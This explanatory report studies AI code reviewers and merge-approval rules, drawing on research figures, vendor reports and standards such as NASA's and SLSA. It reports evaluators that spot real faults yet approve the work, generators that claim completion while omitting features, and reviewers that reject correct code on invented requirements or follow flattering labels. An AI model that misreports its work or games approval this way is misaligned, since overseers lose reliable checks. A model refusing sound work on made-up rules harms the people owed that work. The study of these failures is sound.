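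The evaluator was also poor at first. It found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It tended to test superficially and missed subtler bugs. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. Even then, it missed bugs in features it hadn't tested thoroughly. Rajasekaran concluded that separation doesn't remove a model's leniency, but that making a separate evaluator sceptical is much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

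Nobody who wanted the game maker had approved the agents' criteria. Users had to create characters before they could fill a level, but the screen didn't show this, and Rajasekaran had to work it out. Two agents can agree on 27 criteria and verify them all without checking whether a newcomer could use the program.

Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.6, and Rajasekaran tried removing parts of the harness one at a time. The new model no longer needed sprints, so the evaluator could wait until the end of the build. The evaluator was an unnecessary expense on tasks that the generator now handled well alone, but it still helped on harder ones. One build, a music production program, took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, although the specification required this. In the next round it found that the record button switched on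 and off without recording anything.

Rajasekaran advises paying for an evaluator when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. Those tasks are hard to identify, because a generator that leaves out a feature may still report that it has finished. A team could run the evaluator on a sample of supposedly easy tasks to see whether it finds problems.

### Wrong patches that reviewers accepted

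*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested a similar procedure with newer models. Each reviewer received a bug report from Django, a coding agent's patch, and a runnable copy of the code. It could write its own tests but had no access to the internet, the coding agent's messages or the tests that the researchers used for scoring. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

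All 90 patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers classified 35 as correct and 55 as wrong, mostly because those 55 failed a stricter set of tests. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted (low / medium / high effort) | Correct patches rejected (low / medium / high effort) | Average cost at high effort |
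|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% | 12 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% | 0.8 cents |

Even the best reviewer accepted almost half of the wrong patches. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, a team can be 83% confident in a patch before review and 91% confident after Opus at medium effort approves it. The wrong patches were hard to catch because each had already passed one set of tests. But a reviewer usually sees a change after the author's tests have passed, so this is a fair test of what a team needs from a reviewer.

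Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect that made it wrong. The reviewers may have dismissed a real problem, as Rajasekaran's evaluator did. They may also have been right to approve, because the stricter tests came from Django's own fixes and sometimes checked behaviour that the bug report hadn't clearly requested. A model compared the tests with the bug reports and classed the tested behaviour as required for only six of the 55 patches, not required for 32 and unclear for 14. The other three failed no test, but the researchers found them wrong by reading the code.

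At high effort, Opus accepted one of the six patches that broke a clear requirement and 17 of the 32 patches whose tests went beyond the report. Six patches are too few to show that reviewers do well when the requirements are clear. But the difference suggests that a written criterion would help, because the reviewer would no longer have to decide whether an awkward case matters.

Some approvals involved very little work. At low effort, Opus skipped its hidden reasoning in 18 of 90 reviews and approved the patch in all 18, including six patches that were wrong. In 23 of the 90 reviews, it ran no tests from the command line. A team should therefore ask for the commands and their output with every approval as well as every rejection.

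Opus also remembered many of Django's repairs from its training. Given only the bug reports, it reproduced 67% of the official repair lines that didn't appear in those reports. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches when it could recall the whole official repair, but 27% when it could recall only part. Perhaps it approved patches that resembled the repair it remembered, although those bugs may also have been harder to judge. The results may not carry over to private code that the model has never seen.

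Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, whose software reviews each change this way, so they had no obvious reason to make the reviewers look bad. A bigger concern is that some patches were reclassified after the reviews, which lowered the acceptance rates. Under the original classification, Opus accepted 55% of the wrong patches at both medium and high effort.

### Adding a second reviewer

Repeating the same review is unlikely to help much. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the patches again at high effort, it gave the same verdict every time.

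A different model helped a little. Opus at medium effort stopped 29 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort stopped 27, including 22 that Opus also stopped. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 34, but it would also have sent back any correct patch that either model rejected.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a larger gain with the code and documents from the earlier experiment, all produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a good reviewer rather than because it was a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, did no better alone than Opus 4.6 in a fresh session.

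### Rejecting correct code

A reviewer that rejects everything is useless, even though it never approves a faulty change. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) measured how often models reject correct code. It used over 700 short programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy solution. Five models read a task and a solution and decided, without running the code, whether it met the requirement.

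Jin and Chen asked the question in three ways. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the third told the model to explain and fix any code that it rejected. On HumanEval, one of the three collections of tasks, the models wrongly rejected these shares of the correct solutions:

| Model | Yes or no | With an explanation | With an explanation and a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
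| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

GPT-4o became stricter when it had to justify its verdict. With the longest prompt, it accepted none of the faulty HumanEval solutions, compared with four when it answered only yes or no. But it also wrongly rejected 120 correct solutions, up from 43. For most teams, those 77 extra rejections outweigh the benefit of catching four more faulty solutions.

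The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing out its reasons can't have led GPT-4o to reject the code. The request for a fix may have suggested that something needed fixing. This is another reason not to ask the reviewer for repairs.

In 48.2% of the explanations for wrong rejections, the model claimed that the program's logic was flawed, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14.1%, it relied on a requirement it had invented. Some explanations contradicted the verdict. In 93% of 61 contradictory answers, GPT-4o rejected the code while arguing that it was correct.

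Jin and Chen reduced these errors by testing the models' proposed fixes. They overturned a rejection if the original code passed the tests and behaved the same as the "fixed" version, or if the fix broke something. In a new run on HumanEval, GPT-4o's wrong rejections fell from 70.7% to 23.2%, while its wrong approvals rose from zero to 1.8%. The method relied partly on the benchmark's own tests, and a team with tests that good has less need for the model's review.

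The reviewers in the experiment by Shen and colleagues made the opposite error, accepting many wrong patches and rejecting few correct ones. Their models were newer, could run the code, and were told not to reject a patch over minor matters. The faults were also harder to find than bugs planted in short functions. Because all of these differed at once, we can't tell which change helped most, but 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch included a specific failing input or a command and its result. A rule requiring such evidence would exclude many of the unsupported rejections that Jin and Chen describe.

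Some rejections that count as errors may still be useful. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, a reviewer rejected a correct patch 27 times, and 18 of those rejections concerned a real defect that Django's official repair also had. A maintainer would probably want to know about such a defect, even if the patch should be accepted.

Anyone who tunes a reviewer to be more sceptical, as Rajasekaran did, should therefore count its wrong rejections as well as its wrong approvals. Rajasekaran's account gives no figure for either.

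### Descriptions that sway the verdict

Reviewers may also respond to how the code is described. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave models pairs of answers to programming tasks, one right and one wrong, and asked which was better. They then added a short note about each answer without changing the answers, for example calling one a "refined revision" and the other an unrefined draft. They tested 12 kinds of bias on three models, using 5,352 pairs.

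The favourable note always went with the answer shown first. On tasks that involved writing code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, chose correctly this often:

| Note about the first answer | Accuracy when the first answer was right | Accuracy when the second answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 44% |
| It follows a standard expert handbook | 78% | 24% |
| It is a refined revision | 87% | 17% |
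| It has a confident, constructive tone | 93% | 8% |
| It is long and highly detailed | 30% | 72% |

The model's accuracy rose to 93% because it was choosing the first answer nearly every time, whether or not that answer was right. The note about length pushed it towards the second answer instead. A larger model from the same family, Qwen3-4B, reacted less strongly. With the "refined" note, its accuracy rose from 67.5% to 76.7% when the note favoured the right answer, and fell from 75.4% to 65.5% when it favoured the wrong one.

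The researchers also tested a commercial GPT model, but to save money they tested it only with the correct answer first. Its accuracy at recognising a correct test fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when a note attributed that test to a well-known model and the other to an anonymous system. Because a well-known name can count against a correct test, a team can't safely guess which way a label will bias a particular reviewer.

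Choosing between two answers is different from accepting or rejecting one change, and two of the three models were tiny. But authors commonly describe their changes as clean, complete or in line with best practice, and an agent's closing report may do so very confidently. To avoid this problem, the procedure withholds the report from the reviewer. If the reviewer needs facts from the author, such as how to start the program, someone can supply only those facts.

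### What companies report from everyday use

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that OpenAI's AI code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company by October 2025. It also reviewed every pull request inside OpenAI. The reviewer could examine the whole repository and run code. In tests, GPT-5 found more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms with this access than when it read only the edited lines.

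OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall, the share of real faults that a reviewer finds, in return for better precision, the share of its findings that are correct. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They want each finding to be worth the trouble it causes, which they express as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

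Suppose a correct finding saves an hour, checking any finding takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The reviewer should report a possible fault if it is more than 37.5% likely to be real. If a correct finding would save eight hours instead, the threshold falls to 6%. A reviewer of payment code should therefore report doubts that would not be worth raising about a private notebook.

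Pull request authors at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex changes. Trębacz and colleagues take the similarity of the two rates as a sign that the reviewer is not more lenient toward its own code, though they say they can't measure this directly.

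Another test limited how much work the reviewer could do and counted the known faults it found. It found fewer in Codex's code than in human code, and its results dropped more on Codex's code as the limit tightened. But an earlier AI reviewer had found the known faults and people had confirmed them, so the test could not include faults that both had missed.

*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes Anthropic's reviewer, which does more work on each change. Several agents search for bugs at the same time, check the findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and typically costs $15 to $25, over 100 times as much as the most expensive setting that Shen and colleagues tried. After Anthropic adopted the reviewer, the share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer found something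 in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines.

One of those small changes was a single line that looked routine but would have stopped a service from authenticating its users. The engineer fixed it before the merge and said later that they wouldn't have caught it alone.

Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true share may be higher, because an engineer who ignores a doubtful finding may not bother to mark it. In public projects, most people who disagree with an AI reviewer's comment don't reply. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers and found that only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved ones received a reply. The most common reasons developers gave were that the suggestion was wrong or that they had written the code that way on purpose.

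Cynthia and colleagues counted a comment as useful if a person marked it as resolved or said they had dealt with it. About 71% of the comments qualified, but some of the faults they pointed out may have remained. Alenezi used simulated histories to test a rule that treats a complaint as resolved once the lines around it change. In cases where the fault was still there, the rule was wrong 72.9% of the time. Because the histories were simulated, the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens on GitHub. OpenAI's measure is somewhat stricter than Cynthia and colleagues' because it requires a change to the code, but the change might not fix the problem.

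Developers can accept more of a reviewer's comments when it looks for fewer kinds of problems. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes a tool that looks only for security problems. In one company's production line, developers accepted 84% of its comments on C and C++ code and 71% of those on Java code.

None of these rates measures how many faults a reviewer misses. For example, in a set of changes with 100 faults, a cautious reviewer might make 20 comments, 18 of them correct, while a talkative one makes 150, 70 of them correct. If authors act on every correct comment and ignore the rest, the cautious reviewer has a rate of 90% but misses 82 faults, while the talkative one has a rate of 47% and misses 30.

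Developers seem to notice gaps in AI reviews. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 54% of developers said that AI review comments were incomplete at least half the time. To improve the comments, 55% gave the AI reviewer instructions specific to their team or repository.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports what share of all faults its reviewer misses in everyday use. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix, but they give no numbers, and they warn teams not to treat a review without comments as a guarantee. Anthropic's product documentation, *Code Review*, says that the findings neither approve nor block a change. A team that wants to rely on a clean review can first run the reviewer on old changes whose faults were found only after the merge, and count how many of those faults it catches.

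## Who may give final approval, and what separation costs

Anthropic's reviewer leaves the decision about a change to people, but other companies let a model take part in it. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators could count an approval by the company's AI assistant, Copilot, towards the number of approvals a change needs. Unless an administrator allows this, Copilot's review only includes an opinion on whether the change is ready, which the team may ignore.

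A team makes an opinion binding with a merge gate, a software rule that keeps a change out of the shared version until it meets set conditions. Each condition takes somebody's time, so the team has to decide which ones are worth having.

### A change at the gate

Suppose the coding agent has fixed the voucher fault in the online shop's cancellation feature and proposes the change again. The shop blocks direct edits to its shared version, so the pull request must go through the gate.

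Before a change can be merged, software builds the proposed version and runs the required checks, and any failure blocks the merge. A pull request can edit the files that define these checks, so GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells reviewers to be especially alert to such edits. When Copilot's coding agent writes a change, GitHub by default doesn't run the checks until a person allows it, because the checks may have access to passwords and other secrets. The agent then has to wait for its test results. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators skip this step and accept the risk.

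Someone other than the author must then approve the change. A colleague tests it against the six acceptance criteria, finds that vouchers now work, and approves it. Then the agent edits one more line. If the approval still counted, that line would enter the shared version although only the agent had seen it. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from a foundation for open-source security, warns that an attacker could add dangerous code this way just before the merge. It recommends a setting that cancels approvals when the code is edited again.

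If the colleague can also edit the pull request, they could add a line of their own and then approve the whole change, including that line. GitHub offers a stricter setting that prevents this by requiring someone else to approve the most recent edit. Mergify's *Merge protections honor GitHub's "require approval of most recent push"* (2026) describes how a separate merging tool now enforces the same condition.

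An approval can become outdated even if nobody edits the change. Under GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), an approval goes stale if the point where the change branches off from the shared version moves after the review. The same edits can have a different effect when they start from a different version of the code.

The shop also needs a way to make exceptions. If the checkout fails on a Saturday night and only one programmer is awake, waiting for a second approval could do more damage than a hasty repair. The shop can name the people who may skip the second approval, have them record the reason, and ask a colleague to review the repair on Monday. Without this procedure, somebody will probably switch off the approval rule and may forget to switch it back on. Datadog's *GitHub review settings altered to skip review after PR push* describes an alert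 that warns a company when someone disables either of the settings that govern edits made after approval.

The software can check that an approval exists, but not whether the approver tried the feature or whether anyone met the approver's conditions. That is how two changes at Bashi AI were merged without the fix their reviewer had asked for.

### How formal rules define independence

Several industries have written rules about who may assess software. NASA has some of the strictest. NASA's *SWE-141* requires independent verification and validation for its most important projects, including human spaceflight, projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime, and some cheaper ones with high-priority payloads. The assessors must be independent in three respects:

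- **Technical:** they took no part in developing the software.
- **Managerial:** they answer to a separate chain of command and choose what to examine, how and when.
- **Financial:** the developers' organisation doesn't control their budget.

Assessors need managerial and financial independence because a manager with a deadline could otherwise tell a competent assessor to stop looking. In a 1993 report on Space Shuttle software, the National Academies advised assessing more of the software when an undiscovered error would have serious consequences, especially if the changes are large and deadlines are critical. They added that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to assess less. NASA therefore decides on exceptions centrally instead of letting projects exempt themselves. If the agency can't fund an assessment, the project must pay for it or obtain a waiver.

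Even NASA's assessors report their conclusions to the project team and others, who make the final decision. The assessors also negotiate their plan with the project, which is hard to reconcile with complete freedom to choose what they examine.

NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) refers readers to IEEE 1012, a general engineering standard, for further definitions. The IEEE standard describes independence in the same three respects and sets minimum checking tasks for each "integrity level", a grade based on how serious a failure would be.

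DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure would not affect safety. At higher levels, people other than the developer must do more of the verification, although a suitable tool can sometimes do it instead.

The payment-card industry has a narrower rule. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) covers software that companies handling card data develop for their own use. Its requirement 6.2.3.1, reproduced on WithPCI's page, applies when people review the code by hand. The reviewers must be people other than the author who know how to review code and write it securely, and management must approve the change before release.

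However, WithPCI also reproduces a note that allows automated review instead of manual review. The requirement for a different person, read literally, applies only to manual reviews, so a company with an automated reviewer might comply without involving a second person. The rule is meant to find security flaws, so the shop could comply with it and still not know whether cancelling an order restores the voucher.

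SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that software producers use to show customers how they made a program. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels of control over code changes, and each organisation chooses a level based on what it wants to promise. Only level 4 requires "two or more trusted persons" to agree to every change, and trusted persons are by definition human. They must agree to the final version, so any later edit needs another review.

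An organisation may make a standing exception for a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates outside libraries, but only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. If the organisation suspends a control, it can claim continuous enforcement only from when it restores that control.

### When a person instructs an agent

Most of these rules assume the author is a person. If a programmer asks Copilot to build a feature, the pull request appears under Copilot's name. A gate that only compared the author's account with the approver's would count the programmer's approval as independent.

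While GitHub's coding agent was in public preview, GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* said that people who had assigned a task to Copilot could not approve the result in repositories that required approvals. GitHub now lets them approve it but doesn't count their approval towards the required number, so somebody else must also approve the change.

In effect, GitHub treats the person who gave the agent the task as an author, even if they wrote none of the code. Whether this is fair depends on what they contributed. The shop's manager, who wrote the criteria for the cancellation feature, may be the best person to judge whether it does what the shop wants. A programmer who misread the manager's request and passed the mistake on to the agent would be a poor judge. GitHub's software can't distinguish these cases, so excluding both people from giving approval is a reasonable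 default. It also stops one person from using an agent to add code to the shared version without anyone else's approval.

But the rule could have an odd result now that Copilot can approve changes. In August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. It is unclear from the September announcement whether Copilot's approval can count towards the required number for those changes. If it can, a repository that requires one approval would accept it from another Copilot model but not from the person who requested the change.

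SLSA avoids this by counting people. If an agent submits a change, two people must review it, and one of them could be the person who gave the agent the task. A reviewer model doesn't count as one of the two. An organisation might try to classify the model as a trusted robot, but it probably doesn't qualify if it takes instructions from a file that the author can edit alone.

Companies may also want extra approval for AI-assisted changes. After Amazon's shopping site suffered several outages in March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* described a new policy, citing an internal email that the Financial Times had obtained. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on changes made with AI. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI,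 and that none involved AI-written code.

Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon attributed that incident to an engineer who acted on inaccurate information. If so, a senior engineer could have read the code carefully without finding the cause. The reported policy would also have selected changes by how people wrote them instead of by what they could damage, so it would have covered many harmless changes and missed dangerous ones that a junior engineer typed by hand.

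### One person behind every approval

Suppose the shop has only one programmer, who directs the coding agent, writes the reviewer model's instructions and gives the final approval. The record lists an author, a reviewer and an approver, but one person controls all three roles.

The reviewer model may still be useful, because it didn't write the change and could find the voucher fault by trying the feature. But it has no managerial or financial independence from the programmer, who can respond to an awkward finding by softening its instructions, replacing it with a more lenient model or no longer paying for it. The programmer might have a good reason, such as too many false alarms, but nobody else would be there to judge it.

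The programmer is accountable for all three verdicts, because neither model can be held accountable. A customer or manager shouldn't take the record to mean that three people accepted responsibility. Giving agents separate accounts and recording which person answers for each agent's decisions would prevent the confusion over Manji's approvals at Bashi AI.

A lone programmer can still release software, and many small projects have nobody else to approve it. The programmer should then record that the author certified the change. For an unusually risky change, such as one to code that moves customers' money, the programmer could pay an outsider to assess it, though the outsider would depend on the programmer for the fee.

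### The DORA surveys

The best-known evidence against adding approvers comes from DORA, a research group at Google Cloud that studies how organisations deliver software. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) draws on a survey answered by almost 1,000 people who worked in or closely with technology. DORA recruited them through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. It divided respondents into four groups by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from failures, and what share of their changes caused problems.

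Respondents whose significant changes needed approval from a board or senior manager outside the team were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group. DORA found no evidence that such formal approval was associated with a lower share of failed changes. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the highest group.

The figure of 2.6 is less surprising than it sounds, because people were placed in the lowest group partly for slow delivery, and waiting for a board slows delivery. The result on failures matters more, but a survey taken at one time can't establish cause. DORA says organisations often add approvals after problems with their releases, so boards would be more common where changes fail often, even if they prevented some failures. Respondents also reported their own failure rates, and DORA acknowledges its sample probably favoured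 organisations already familiar with the methods it studies.

Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a similar finding from a 2018 book, also called *Accelerate*, that outside approval correlated with slower delivery and recovery but not with failure rates. Two of the book's three authors also worked on the 2019 report, so this isn't independent confirmation. Forrester's *The New Change Management* draws on separate research and reports that sending every change to a board did not correlate with failure rates or availability, the share of time a service works. It also reports that effective change management correlated with much better availability, so the problem may be heavy procedures for low-risk changes rather than control in general.

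DORA agrees that no individual should control a change from start to finish. It recommends that a teammate, rather than the author, approve each change, and that automated tests catch problems early. The teammate can approve the change while working alongside the author or later, before the merge. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* explains that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. However, the published results don't compare a teammate's approval with no second approval, so they don't show how many faults the teammate catches.

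### Routine approval, delay and less careful authors

Boards may also approve almost everything they see. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, analysed over a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. The firms' boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none that year. About 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes.

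The FCA questioned whether boards provided effective assurance. Still, a high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless, because teams may repair or withdraw weak changes before the meeting. Major changes are also riskier to begin with, so their higher incident rate doesn't show that the boards failed.

The firms also made more than 33,000 emergency changes, for which they rushed some of the usual checks. Of these, 1.5% led to a new incident, a slightly lower rate than for other changes. The FCA suggests that staff may have counted further problems as part of the incident they were already fixing, or that they took more care because they knew the risk. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that the checks made no difference.

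Delay can create its own risks. If a board meets once a month, a team may save up 20 changes and release them together. If each change has a 2% chance of causing an incident, the combined release has about a 33% chance of causing at least one. The expected number of faulty changes is the same as if the team had released them one by one, but staff must search 20 changes to find the cause. The FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems, though these firms may also have had newer systems and better tests.

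An outside approver also knows less about the code. At Sony, some engineers tested their own changes because few colleagues understood the component. An outsider may review the code superficially, or the author may have to stop testing to explain how it works. A colleague who helped plan the feature would need less explanation, but is more likely to share any misunderstanding the author has.

Finally, authors may check less carefully when they expect someone else to check. Researchers seem to have measured this very little for code. Suppose an author would normally leave 50 faults in a batch of changes, and a reviewer catches a fifth of them, so 40 remain. If the author relaxes and leaves 63 faults, about 50 remain after review, and the benefit is gone. With a reviewer who catches half the faults, the author would have to leave 100 before the benefit disappeared. The danger is therefore greatest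 with weak reviewers, and a team can reduce it by requiring evidence of the author's self-check before the review starts.

### Matching the approval to the risk

DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because reviewers then have less time for the ones that need real concentration. A rough calculation can help a team decide where a second judge is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that a change is wrong after the author's self-check, d the chance that the judge would catch the fault, L the loss if nobody catches it, and C the cost of the judge's time and the delay. A second judgement pays for itself on average when

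p × d × L > C

Suppose 5% of the shop's changes are wrong, a colleague would catch 40% of the faulty ones, and each review costs €40. Reviewing a change is then worthwhile if a fault would cost more than €2,000. That justifies reviewing a change that could pay thousands of wrong refunds, but not an edit to a help page. The shop can only guess at these numbers, and the calculation leaves out other benefits, such as a colleague learning how the code works. It is still a better reason for an extra approval than the fact that an agent wrote the change.

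The loss depends heavily on whether the shop can undo the change. If new code puts search results in the wrong order, the shop can restore the old version within minutes. Restoring old code won't bring back refunds that customers have already received. Financial firms told the FCA that they needed well-tested plans for going back to the earlier version. Testing matters because an untried reversal can make things worse, as it did at Knight Capital. The shop might adopt rules like these:

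| Change | If it is wrong | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a help page | Someone corrects it in minutes | The author's, after automated checks |
| Reordering search results | The shop loses some sales but can restore the old order | A reviewer model's, with evidence of what it ran |
| Cancelling orders and paying refunds | Money may be hard to recover | A colleague's, after trying every criterion |
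| Deleting old customer records | The shop may lose the records permanently | Two people's, after a trial on a copy and a test of the backup |

Administrators can easily automate some of this by limiting Copilot's approvals to certain files, so the shop could let it approve help pages but not payment code. But file names are only a rough guide to risk, because a small edit to a shared calculation can also affect payments.

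An author's good record on similar tasks can also justify lighter checks, but establishing one takes many changes. Suppose assessors have found no faults in an agent's 50 help-page changes. An agent that got almost 6% of such changes wrong would still have about a one-in-20 chance of that record. By the same standard, the shop would need about 300 faultless changes to be confident that the error rate was below 1%. Only assessed changes count, so the shop should keep assessing a random sample after it relaxes the rule.

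An agent's record with help pages is little evidence of how well it will handle refunds. The record may also become less reliable when the company that makes the agent replaces the underlying model, since the new model may make different mistakes. The shop should then return to the stricter checks until the new model has its own record.
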